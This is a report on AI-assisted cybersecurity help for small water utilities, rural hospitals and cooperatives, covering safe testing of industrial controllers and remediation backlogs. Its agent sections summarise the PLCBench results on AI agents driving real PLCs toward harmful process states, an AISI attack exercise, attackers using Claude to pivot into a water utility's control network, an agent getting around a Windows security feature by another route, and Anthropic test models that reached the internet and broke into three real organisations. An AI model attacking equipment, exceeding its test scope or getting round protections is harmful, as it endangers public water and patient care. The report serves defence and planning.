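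Project Lifeline 250 started in South Carolina on October 26 and offers rural hospitals a similar six months of help. Microsoft, Cisco and several security firms are taking part (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). They will defend hospital networks, identify and replace high-risk and outdated devices, and supply physical backup devices after an attack so that the hospital can keep providing critical care. When a medical scanner can no longer get updates, replacing it is more useful than finding another vulnerability in it. Replacements are expensive, though, and the organisers have not announced how many devices they will pay for.

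Only some of these programmes use frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available.

| Programme | Who can join | Reached so far | Frontier AI? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-ISAC pilot | A first group chosen from public bodies and water systems | Size not announced | Yes, through Daybreak | Six months |
| Water Watch Center | About 45,000 small water utilities | About 100 have made contact, fewer are monitored | None announced | As long as grants last |
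| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Perhaps 65,000 utilities | 500 places in the first phase | None announced | No time limit |
| Project Watershed 250 | More than 10,400 water and wastewater systems in Texas | Not published | AI tools, but which models is unclear | To the end of February 2027 |
| Project Lifeline 250 | Rural hospitals in South Carolina | Not published | None announced | To late April 2027 |

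The MS-ISAC pilot is the only programme that clearly gives small operators a frontier model, and the operators' own staff use it. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program comes closer to having an intermediary run the tool, because firms like Dragos search their customers' systems with Anthropic's models, but those customers can already pay for Dragos. In December 2026, a small operator will have difficulty finding a programme that runs an offensive-grade tool on its behalf for free.

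### Accounts for everyone or shared specialists

OpenAI argues for wide direct access. It says attackers will soon have comparable models, so defenders should test their systems now, while they still have an advantage. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential security capabilities to hospitals on the "last mile, where it's needed most".

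The slow growth of intermediaries supports this view. If 100 utilities contact the Water Watch Center every three and a half months, the centre will need more than a century to hear from all 45,000. The pace will presumably increase, but a developer can approve an account in days. Direct access also means fewer people see the list of weaknesses. And the person who best understands an odd-looking connection to the chlorine controller already works at the plant.

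In arguing for intermediaries, Braun describes a utility with two employees, one of whom also had to run the town's Fourth of July parade. "We can send them alerts all day," he told Cybersecurity Dive, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it." David Mussington, the former CISA official, doubts that small operators have the teams to run the most advanced tools. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that organisations with access also need to know where to start.

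James Lyne, who runs SANS, takes a position somewhere between the two. He told Greig that the best technology won't protect a utility whose staff can't use it, and the foundation's answer is to train them. Training keeps the skill within the utility, but a utility with two employees loses half of it when one retires.

Much of the disagreement is about how far a model can replace a specialist. If a model can explain a finding clearly enough for a plant operator to judge, and can prepare a repair that is easy to check and undo, a two-person utility needs much less outside help. Models are improving quickly at both. However, Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems.

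For most small operators, the case for having an intermediary run the tool is stronger than the case for direct access, at least for live tests. The evidence from earlier programmes is fairly clear that few small utilities take up a free tool when a developer or agency merely offers it. Direct access makes more sense for operators with at least one employee who understands networks, and for reviewing saved copies of settings, where a mistake wastes an hour rather than causing an outage.

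Money to pay specialists may be scarcer than AI credits. A tenth of OpenAI's $1 billion, if it were cash, would pay about 670 specialists $150,000 each for a year. If each specialist served 50 operators, together they could serve more than 33,000, equal to two-thirds of all community water systems. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, so spending the same amount on salaries would cost it more. Still, sending specialists along with the credits would probably protect more small towns than sending credits alone.

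### When a supplier, a pilot or an intermediary fails

An operator that builds its security work around one developer's model can lose access to that model at short notice. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and it tells customers that a purchase doesn't guarantee Daybreak access. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user describes losing approved Blue access through a fault at OpenAI and then failing the new identity check. This is one person's account, but a utility that lost access in the middle of a repair would have the same problem.

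Politics can also interrupt access to a model. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology. A judge temporarily blocked both measures in late March. An intermediary that depended on federal money and on Anthropic's model might have had to choose between them.

Neither problem is a strong reason to avoid the tools, because several developers now sell comparable models. Operators can protect themselves by keeping their device lists, findings and repair records in ordinary files that any model or person can read. An intermediary can do this more easily, because it can compare suppliers and switch all the operators it serves at once. The Water Watch Center chose five monitoring firms partly to test their different approaches.

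Short pilots are a more serious problem. Starks reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director has not announced what will happen when its two pilots end. If a water utility stopped paying for monitoring because Watershed 250 provided it, the utility might have no monitoring from March. Both pilots are also in Republican-led states, and Minnesota, where attackers targeted more than 30 systems in July, has neither.

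The case for a short pilot is that nobody yet knows which services help. CyberScoop reports that the Texas programme is meant to "find out what works". *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the South Carolina programme will evaluate technologies for use across the country. A short pilot is reasonable if the organisers measure and publish the results. Meanwhile, a participant can ask for help that outlasts the pilot, such as replacing an old device or moving a PLC behind a gateway, and keep paying for any service it can't do without.

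Longer programmes can run out of money as well. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive that the Water Watch Center could sustain its current work but not expand to tens of thousands of utilities on grants. "Eventually, the federal government has to step in and pay for this," Braun said, and suggested increasing an existing contract with the National Rural Water Association.

A failure at an intermediary could affect hundreds of operators at once. In an invented example, 500 utilities each have a 2% chance of a break-in every year, for an average of 10 break-ins. An intermediary cuts each utility's chance to 1%, which lowers the average to five. But attackers also have a 1% chance each year of breaking into the intermediary and, through it, all 500 utilities. That adds an average of five break-ins, so the total is still 10. An intermediary can therefore improve each member's own security without reducing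 the average number of break-ins.

Attacks would also be harder to recover from because they could hit many towns at once. When one town loses its controls, neighbouring towns and the contractor can help, but they can't help 500 towns on the same morning. Similarly, in the Change Healthcare and Synnovis attacks, one supplier's failure left many hospitals and clinics without a service they all needed.

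Splitting the work among separate firms limits the damage from a break-in. If five firms each serve 100 of the utilities, with the same 1% chance of a break-in at each firm, the average damage stays the same, but one break-in reaches at most 100 utilities. Limiting what the intermediary can do helps more, because it also lowers the average damage. A firm that can only read copies of logs and settings cannot stop a pump. If it needs access to running equipment, the operator can turn the connection on for an agreed test and off afterwards.

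### The town, the hospital and the cooperative

The invented town, with 3,000 people and two plant operators, qualifies for more help than it could use. It can apply to the Water Watch Center and the foundation and, if it owns its water system, can probably use OpenAI's government offer. It should start with the Center, because nobody reads the town's logs and a volunteer could help with repairs. Direct Daybreak access would give the two operators an account to secure, and the town would have nobody qualified to review the results. Instead, a volunteer could spend an afternoon helping them use a general-purpose model to check a copy of their modem settings.

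The 25-bed hospital has fewer programmes to choose from, because the Water Watch Center and the foundation serve only utilities. It can join Lifeline 250 if it is in South Carolina, or apply for OpenAI's credits, and if a county owns it, it may qualify for the half-price offer. It has three IT staff, so it can reasonably run a model itself on saved copies of its settings, with the IT manager running the review and a colleague checking the results. For a test on the live network, the hospital should first meet the conditions on the readiness checklist and then hire a firm that knows medical devices.

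The cooperative can do the most itself. Its security employee could apply for Blue and examine the control room's saved settings, with an operations engineer as the reviewer. OpenAI gives electric grid operators priority for credits, but the cooperative probably can't get the government price because its customers own it. If its 20,000 customers each pay about $2,000 a year, its revenue is about $40 million and it also qualifies for the foundation's Dragos software, which would help keep its device list current. An attack test is too much for one employee, so the cooperative should pay an outside firm to run it, leaving the employee free to stop the test.

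## Testing without disrupting live equipment

Even an experienced outside firm can stop a pump by accident, because some industrial and medical devices fail when they receive messages that an office computer would handle. An operator can avoid most of this risk by learning as much as possible from files, recorded traffic and spare devices before anyone sends a message to equipment in use.

### Why a harmless message can stop a device

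A security test often begins with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which reply. A port scan then tries to connect to each of a device's ports, the numbered entry points for its services. An office computer can answer thousands of these messages without its user noticing.

A PLC has limited processing power and memory, so a scan can overload it. In simple models, the processor that repeats the control program many times a second also handles network messages, so each pass takes longer if messages arrive too quickly. Many PLCs have a watchdog, a timer that halts the program when one pass takes too long, which may turn off the pump it controls. A small PLC may also have memory for only a handful of connections, so a scanner that opens connections and abandons them can lock out the control room.

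Weak network software causes other failures. A programmer may have assumed that every message would come from the manufacturer's own software, in the right order and of the right length. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, explains that these mistakes can go unnoticed in regular use and appear only when a scan tries a wider range of messages. It adds that the processors in control systems are often generations behind those in office computers, and that scan traffic can overwhelm an old, slow network.

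CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ran 53 tests on 31 devices from seven manufacturers to measure how often they fail (Lueders, 2007, *Control-System Cyber-Security (CS)2*). In one set of results, 17% crashed and 15% failed in other ways. In another set, 25% crashed. If each of a plant's ten controllers had a 17% chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crashing would be 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰).

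That is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary scan. CircleID's *Large Hadron Collider Nessus and the Interwebz* explains that CERN's tests included deliberate overloads and attacks as well as scanning. But the tested devices were idle, and Lueders noted that busy ones seemed to fail more often. Newer equipment may be sturdier, but small plants keep their controllers for decades, and CERN wrote some 20 years later that the security of control systems had not changed much.

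### Documented accidents

Duggan describes three accidents. During a ping sweep of a network that controlled robotic arms nine feet long, one arm left standby and swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room was out of its reach. At a chip factory, a ping sweep meant only to list the devices on the network froze a production system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. A gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, but they strayed into a part connected to the control system and locked up the control system. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

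The US standards agency NIST repeats all three accidents in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), citing the Sandia report. Neither document names the companies, explains exactly why the devices failed, or dates the accidents, so we know only that they happened before March 2005. NIST calls its list a limited selection, but the most recent scanning accident on it happened at least 18 years before the guide was published.

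In a better-documented failure, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had to shut down a reactor by hand in August 2006 after PLCs stopped responding and two water pumps failed. No security test was involved. Later testing found that these devices crashed when they received too much network traffic. The plant had backup PLCs, but NIST notes that they were on the same network. A small utility should check whether its backup controller shares a network with the primary before relying on the backup during a test.

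The nearest hospital equivalent is an antivirus scan. On February 8, 2016, a monitor went black during a heart procedure, and the sedated patient had to wait about five minutes while staff restarted the program, according to HIPAA Journal (2016). IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* reports that the hospital's antivirus software was scanning the computer every hour, against the manufacturer's advice. The procedure continued successfully after the restart. An antivirus scan could also permanently delete a new eye image, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017), a notice from the US regulator of medical devices.

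Both cases involve software checking files on a computer, so they are weak evidence about network scans. A 2019 recall of a Dräger patient monitor is more relevant, although it describes a risk rather than an accident. The notice, copied in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0258-2020* (2019), says security flaws could make the monitor restart or lose its alarms.

Accidents may be more common than these few cases suggest. A company has little reason to publicise a test that stopped its plant. In hospitals, busy staff may replace a faulty device without investigating it. HIT Consultant's *Do We Know When Medical Devices Fail* (2020) reports that at least 1.1 million device incidents since 2016 went into an internal FDA collection instead of being described individually in the agency's public database. Nobody counts the scans that cause no trouble either, so the accident rate can't be calculated.

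### Testing from documents to live equipment

A small operator can reduce the risk by starting with tests that cannot touch its equipment and moving on only when a question remains.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Risk to equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and exported settings | Open firewall rules, old accounts, missing passwords, software versions | Undocumented devices, or changes made since the export | None once staff have the files |
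| Internet exposure seen from outside | Devices and login pages that a stranger can reach | Anything behind a gateway, or at an address nobody knows about | None if staff look up existing records, low if they send a few messages |
| Passive listening | Which devices communicate, with whom, and sometimes their passwords | Silent devices and services nobody is using | Low, mostly while connecting the listening equipment |
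| Spare device on a bench | Whether a scan crashes the device and whether an exploit works | Effects on the rest of the plant | None if the bench is truly separate |
| Live equipment in a planned window | Whether weaknesses in several devices combine into a way in | Anything outside the agreed scope and time | Highest |

Existing records can replace some scanning. Duggan suggests reading network switches' tables of connected devices, checking router settings, and tracing cables by hand. Staff can find open ports by running a command on the machine itself instead of scanning it over the network. They can also look up published flaws using the version number shown in the device's menu.

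Staff can start by looking up their own addresses on Shodan to see what is visible from the internet. Strangers already scan exposed controllers, so one more careful check adds little risk. Controllers deep inside the plant may never have been scanned, so staff can't assume they would keep working during a scan.

Passive listening means copying the network's traffic to a separate computer. It can find a forgotten device if the device sends something during the recording, so a pump that runs only in August won't appear in a recording made in March. Connecting the listening equipment may mean unplugging a cable or changing a switch's settings, so it needs the plant operator's agreement.

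Testers can safely risk damaging spare devices. Hospitals often have an advantage over utilities here because they own many identical infusion pumps and regularly take some out of use. Rapid7 (2019) describes a test of pumps that were awaiting maintenance and were connected to a separate management server. The tester scanned every port and found one unexpectedly open. The FBI recommends scanning medical devices before installation and working with manufacturers on weaknesses in devices already in use.

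A utility with no spare equipment could test on a simulation. *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for security research because it is unrealistic and sometimes hazardous to experiment on a working control system. A simulated PLC can show whether a false command would overflow a tank, but not whether a ping sweep would freeze the real controller, because the simulation does not run the manufacturer's network software.

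A live test is worth considering only when other tests leave an important question unanswered, such as whether an intruder could get from the billing office to the pumps. Duggan says operations staff must know about the test and, where manual control is possible, people who can take over must be present. The operator should also choose a quiet time, when the tank is full or the ward is empty. Even with these precautions, Duggan would keep scans away from systems that control critical processes. That rule is strict, but a utility with a few old PLCs loses little by following it.

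### How AI agents have performed on industrial equipment

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could turn access to a programmable logic controller (PLC) into physical harm. The researchers connected four real PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to computer simulations of tanks and heating processes. Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values controlled the process. Five models each tried all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, with at most 100 actions and one hour per run.

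| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read a value | 142 |
| Changed a value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

GPT 5.5 reached the harmful goal in 38 of its 48 runs, and no other model did so more than 15 times. The agents used the controllers' ordinary commands for reading and changing values. Their success depended heavily on the equipment. They read a value in all 60 runs on the Siemens PLC but in only 12 of 60 on the Mitsubishi.

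For someone planning a security test, the 115 runs that reached a warning state matter more than the 75 full successes, because a tester doesn't want to disturb the process even briefly. Of the runs that changed a value the process uses, 84% went on to cause such a disturbance. A well-meant test should cause far fewer, since Zhou and colleagues had told the agents to cause harm. But changed values led to disturbances often enough that an operator should decide beforehand whether an agent may change any values at all.

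Other tests used simulated or model plants. In Cooling Tower, an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent attempts a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview failed the exercise in April 2026, though AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The exercise had no active defences, and the agent started with access to the network.

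In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran the most directly useful test for defenders. They had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that the researchers estimated the agent cut the work from several weeks to three hours. At that speed, defenders can change a setting and repeat an attack to see whether the change worked.

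In July 2026 Moreno Carullo, a founder of Nozomi Networks, said industrial systems were "missing from the picture" for Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber (Willing, 2026, *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). The *PLCBench* results, published a month later, suggest that general models can already operate some common controllers without special preparation, but they don't show whether an agent can safely test a working plant. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI security research often assumes offline testing, while operators must keep their systems running and have few opportunities to test them. Hospitals have even less evidence to rely on, because none of these tests included a medical device.

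### What an agent adds to the risk

An AI agent could repeat the gas utility's accident without anyone telling it to leave the office network. IANS's *Hackers Used Anthropic’s Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that when attackers used Claude against the utility, the model found a route from the office network to the industrial one, identified a vulnerable login page and tried common passwords on it, all without prior information about the plant. A defender's agent with a broad instruction to find weaknesses might do the same.

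Agents also look for another way when a step fails. In the Pacific Northwest test, one of the researchers' tools for getting past a Windows security feature failed, so Claude used a different known method. This is helpful in a laboratory, but in a plant the first method may have failed because of a protection that the tester should have left alone.

The faster an AI agent works, the less time people have to notice a mistake. Even the limit that Zhou and colleagues set allowed their agents ten successful operations a second. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left Anthropic's models connected to the internet when they should have been in a closed simulation. Three models broke into real organisations, one of them after scanning about 9,000 targets, according to BTW Media. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic discovered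 the incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. An operator should therefore check for itself that a test bench is separate from the plant.

Proving a finding can be the most dangerous step. On a live programmable logic controller, proving that an intruder could change the chlorine dose may require changing it. The usual ways of scoring agents may not discourage such dangerous tests. *PentestJudge* (2025) argues that most evaluations check whether an agent reached its goal, but that professional work also requires it to stay within scope and avoid outages. An agent scored only on reaching its goal loses no points for freezing two controllers on the way.

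A bench test is also less reassuring with an agent than with an ordinary scanner, because the agent may send messages to the live PLC that it never sent to the spare. Besides limiting the agent's permissions, the operator can record the messages it sent on the bench, choose the few needed for the live test, and have a person send only those during the live window. The agent can't adapt during the live test, but it has already had the chance to explore on the bench.

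### Checking a pump controller

The invented town of 3,000 people can learn a lot about one of its pump controllers without a live test, which it isn't ready for. The controller, a PLC, starts a well pump when the water tower is 60% full and stops it at 90%. It communicates with the control room through a cellular modem. The town wants to know whether a stranger could reach the PLC, and what would happen if one did.

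The contractor's saved copy of the program is two years old, so the contractor plugs a laptop into the PLC and makes a new copy with the manufacturer's software. The contractor also exports the modem's settings. Manufacturers design PLCs for this kind of copying, but the senior operator switches the pump to manual control before the copying starts in case something goes wrong.

The town uses about 300,000 gallons a day, or 12,500 an hour, and the tower holds 200,000. If the work begins with the tower at 90% and the pump then fails completely, the level will take almost five hours to reach 60% (60,000 ÷ 12,500 = 4.8). At double the usual demand it will take about two and a half. The operator allows one hour for the export, and agrees with the contractor to stop and unplug the laptop if any of these things happens:

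- the control room loses its readings
- the PLC shows a fault
- the tower falls below 75%
- a fire or a burst main increases demand

To return the pump to automatic control, the town can adapt a procedure from Zhou and colleagues. After each run, they restored each PLC's values, read them back, and checked that the controller was in run mode. They began another run only if every check passed. The operator likewise reads back the 60% and 90% settings, checks the mode, and compares the level on the control room screen with the gauge on the tower. If anything is wrong, the pump stays in manual control and the contractor stays on site. Otherwise, the operator switches to automatic and watches the level until the pump has started and stopped at the right points, which could take most of the day.

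After the contractor removes any passwords, a general-purpose model reads the exported files. It reports that the modem passes all incoming traffic to the PLC, that the PLC has no password, and that the program appears to accept a stop level above 100%. The contractor can confirm the first two points from the files within minutes. An attacker would need only those two weaknesses, so the contractor should restrict the modem to the control room's address before running a bench test.

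For that test, the contractor lends the town a spare PLC of the same model. Packt's *How to Pentest ICS Environments* recommends giving test copies of network equipment the exact firmware and settings of the live equipment, which is sensible for a PLC too. The contractor loads the saved program onto the spare, which also shows that the backup works. A dial stands in for the tower's level sensor, and a lamp for the pump. Another computer requests readings as often as the control room does, so the PLC isn't idle. The agent's laptop needs an internet connection to reach the model, but the contractor blocks every other outside address, including the live PLC's.

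The agent starts with single messages, continues with a slow scan and then a fast one, and finally tries to set the stop level to 150%. After each step, the operator turns the dial from 50% to 95% and checks that the lamp goes on and off at the right levels. They stop the test if the lamp no longer follows the dial, the PLC shows a fault, or the laptop tries to contact another address. Before continuing, the contractor writes down the last message sent and reloads the program.

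Suppose the slow scan has no effect, the fast scan freezes the PLC with the lamp on, and after a reload the PLC accepts the 150% setting. In the plant, either of the last two results could keep the pump running until the tower overflowed. The town therefore has good reason to forbid scans of the live PLC and to ask the contractor for a fixed upper limit in the program. It still does not know whether even the slow scan would disrupt the live unit, which is older and has more equipment attached.

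After testing, the contractor erases the spare, reloads the original program and checks it against the saved copy. Otherwise someone might install the spare in an emergency with its stop level still set to 150%.

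## Sorting the findings and making repairs

The town's bench test found a handful of weaknesses, which a contractor could deal with in a few visits. A model that reviews a whole hospital may report a hundred. More testing helps only if staff can keep up with the repairs, and even large software projects have fallen behind.

### From finding to patch in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing has produced the most detailed public figures. On May 22, 2026, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, but it did not give a total for fixes. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It published a count at each stage for these projects. The November figures in the table come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

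| Stage | Rated high or critical, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Sent to maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

By May, the model had reported 23,019 findings across all severities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had sent 1,596 of them to maintainers, who had patched 97. Maintainers had patched 6% of the findings sent to them by May and 12% by November.

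The number of findings shrinks at each stage mainly because people have to do the work. By November, people had checked only 17% of the findings. In May, Anthropic had reported 530 confirmed serious vulnerabilities and had another 827 still to report. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. In October, the company still described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

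Outside researchers have been harsher. Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) notes that the ledger is separate from the dashboard, but it is unclear why the ledger shows 217 fixes and the dashboard 629. The two also show different rates of repair. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 VulnCheck had noted earlier. By either count, there were far fewer repairs than new findings in those two months, which numbered nearly 12,000.

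Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%. This makes maintainers look slower than they are, because nobody had told them about most of the findings. They had fixed 4% of the findings reported to them according to the ledger, and 12% according to the dashboard. Anthropic suggested in May that many patches would arrive before its 90-day deadline, but by November some serious flaws had passed the deadline without a public report.

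The 94.2% confirmation rate also needs careful interpretation because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had a much worse experience with findings that no person had reviewed. Of 34 published reports, he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. Specialists have examined curl for decades, so it may have fewer real flaws left than a neglected firewall. But like Stenberg, a small operator will receive findings that no outside firm has checked.

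In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the May data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic now publishes the details of each finding after its deadline passes, but outsiders still can't check most of the findings.

### What the counts mean for an operator

The counts are weak evidence about the safety of a water plant or a hospital because they cover open-source code, not a manufacturer's own PLC firmware or infusion pump software. But some open-source code is used in equipment. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in open62541, a library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and another in wolfSSL, an encryption library found in billions of devices. The wolfSSL flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity.

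The maintainers of wolfSSL have fixed that flaw. A device that contains the library stays vulnerable until its manufacturer builds the corrected version into new firmware and the owner installs it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it.

An operator's workload depends more on how many updates arrive and how urgent they are than on how many vulnerabilities are found. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview and fixed them in a single version of Firefox, which a hospital installs as one update. WaterISAC told its members in April to expect more frequent urgent patches, so a utility may have more repairs to make even if it never runs an AI tool.

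An under-resourced hospital or utility will also have less time to make repairs. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 1, 2027, vendors and maintainers will get 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. If a hospital has one maintenance window every 90 days, the chance that a window falls within that wait drops from a half to a third.

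Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a flaw one model finds no longer stays secret for months, because other models increasingly find it too. It accepts that critical infrastructure can't always meet the new deadlines, and promises to agree a timetable with the vendor in those cases. Small operators won't take part in those talks, so they should tell their vendors how long an update actually takes to install.

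### A queueing model of the backlog

The simple backlog formula near the start of this report treats new findings as a fixed monthly number. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, works out where that number comes from. In the model, a system contains *U* undiscovered vulnerabilities. How quickly people find them depends on the effort they spend (*α*), the number of services and connections an attacker could try (*A*) and how much of the system the tests cover (*q*). AI multiplies the speed by *k*. Only a fraction *θ* of the discoveries is worth acting on, so new work arrives at the rate

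*a* = *θ* × *k* × *α* × *A* × *q* × *U*

Staff can repair at most *μ* vulnerabilities in the same period. The backlog stays stable if *a* is less than *μ*, which sets a limit on how much AI can usefully speed up discovery. If ordinary testing brings a hospital two real problems a month and its staff can repair six, the limit is a threefold speed-up.

*U* also changes over time. New vulnerabilities enter at a rate *η* through updates and changed settings. They leave when somebody finds them, or at a rate *χ* when the owner removes or simplifies equipment. Once *U* settles, discoveries equal *η* − *χ*, and the new work is *θ*(*η* − *χ*) whatever the value of *k*. A faster tool therefore creates more work at the start, but not indefinitely. This is fairly good news for a small plant whose equipment rarely changes, since it can spread the initial work over several limited runs. But the next model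 may find flaws that the current one can't, which would start another rush of work.

Too many findings also make people worse at choosing between them. When there are more new findings than staff can sort, Faghani models triage quality as 1 ÷ (1 + *γ*(*L* − 1)), where *L* is the number of new findings divided by the number staff can sort, and *γ* is their sensitivity to overload. If *γ* is 1 and there are twice as many findings as staff can sort, quality falls to a half and the organisation's exposure doubles in the model. Unrepaired flaws also make it easier for an intruder in one system to reach the next.

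Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with values of *k* from 1 to 10. Backlogs and compromised systems both increased with *k*. Faghani then tested defences at *k* = 8 on a network where a few central systems connect to many others. Doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 vulnerabilities per system and a risk score, which weights compromised systems by importance, of 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60% left a backlog of 0.88 and a score of 0.83. Doing both lowered the score to 0.62.

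Faghani concludes in the abstract that separating systems can limit the spread of an attack better than faster repair in this kind of network, but faster repair did better in the reported scores. Still, the comparison leaves out cost. A small hospital can rarely double its repair staff, but it can often put its scanners on a separate network.

Nobody has tested the model against a real organisation. The inputs are invented, and Faghani presents the results as a check on the model's behaviour, not as a measurement. The simulation also assumes that staff can eventually repair every actionable finding without causing an outage. Neither part of that assumption is true of old controllers. The stability condition is more reliable than the simulated risks because it is simple accounting. A hospital can estimate *μ* by counting the security repairs it finished over the past six months.

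### What the hospital can repair in 40 hours a month

The invented 25-bed hospital has 40 hours a month for repairs. Earlier examples used round figures of six or eight hours per finding, but checking and repairing are separate jobs. If a finding takes one hour to check, 90% of findings are real, and a real one takes six hours to repair, then each finding takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 hours.

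At 6.4 hours each, handling 120 findings from one run would take 768 hours, or about 19 months if the hospital has 40 hours a month for the work. At that rate it can handle 6.25 findings a month, and the backlog grows if new ones arrive faster. Even three new findings a month would stretch the 19 months to 37.

If the first run covers only internet-facing systems and reports 12 findings, the work takes about two months. The table uses the same hours per finding for the other two invented operators.

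| Operator | Repair hours per month | Findings it can handle per month | Time for 12 findings | Time for 120 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town water system | 6 | 0.9 | 13 months | Over 10 years |
| Hospital | 40 | 6.25 | 2 months | 19 months |
| Electric cooperative | 25 | 3.9 | 3 months | 31 months |

Starting with a narrow run and widening it when the repairs are finished is usually better than scanning everything at once. With a full scan, the hospital would probably make a better choice of the 12 most important findings, but checking all 120 would take three months before anyone repaired anything. The hospital would also have to keep the other 108 secret.

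False alarms would add a modest amount of work. Of the 25 curl reports that Stenberg had assessed, only six were real. At that rate, the hospital would spend an average of 2.4 hours on each finding, because staff would reject most of them after an hour. Including the time spent on false alarms, each real vulnerability would take about ten hours to confirm and repair, compared with seven if 90% of findings were real.

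The estimate of 19 months is too high if one repair closes several findings. If the 108 real findings needed only 36 separate repairs, the work would take 120 + 216 = 336 hours, or a little over eight months. Staff should therefore group findings by the repair they need before scheduling any work. A model can do much of this grouping from the reports alone.

### Which findings to repair first

A severity rating is a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. When people checked the 1,752 findings that Anthropic's model had rated high or critical, they agreed with the rating for only 62.4%. Even a correct rating doesn't account for where the affected device is or what it does. Faghani recommends considering whether an attacker can reach the system, whether an exploit exists and how important the system is.

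A small operator can get most of the benefit by asking who can reach the weakness, whether attackers already use it, and how an attack would affect patients or the water supply. The following order takes all three answers into account.

| Order | Finding | Hospital example | Utility example | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reachable from the internet, and attackers already use this kind of weakness | Remote-access portal with a flaw that ransomware gangs exploit | PLC on an open modem with no password | The same day: block access, then repair |
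| 2 | Reachable from the internet, with no known attacks, but able to affect care or supply | New flaw in the portal that doctors use from home | New flaw in the gateway that protects the PLCs | Within days |
| 3 | Reachable only from inside, but able to affect care or supply | Infusion pump server that any office computer can reach | Billing computer that can connect to a PLC | The next maintenance window, with fewer connections allowed until then |
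| 4 | Little effect on care or supply | Old software on an isolated training computer | Weak password on a spare office printer | With routine updates |

Internet-facing weaknesses come first because anyone can try to exploit them at any time. Vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited come next, because most vulnerabilities are never used in attacks. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The true number may be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, and it could rise quickly as attackers get better models.

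CISA publishes a free catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It lists flaws in products, so it won't include a town's open modem or default password. Staff have to add those themselves, using warnings like the ones issued after the July attacks.

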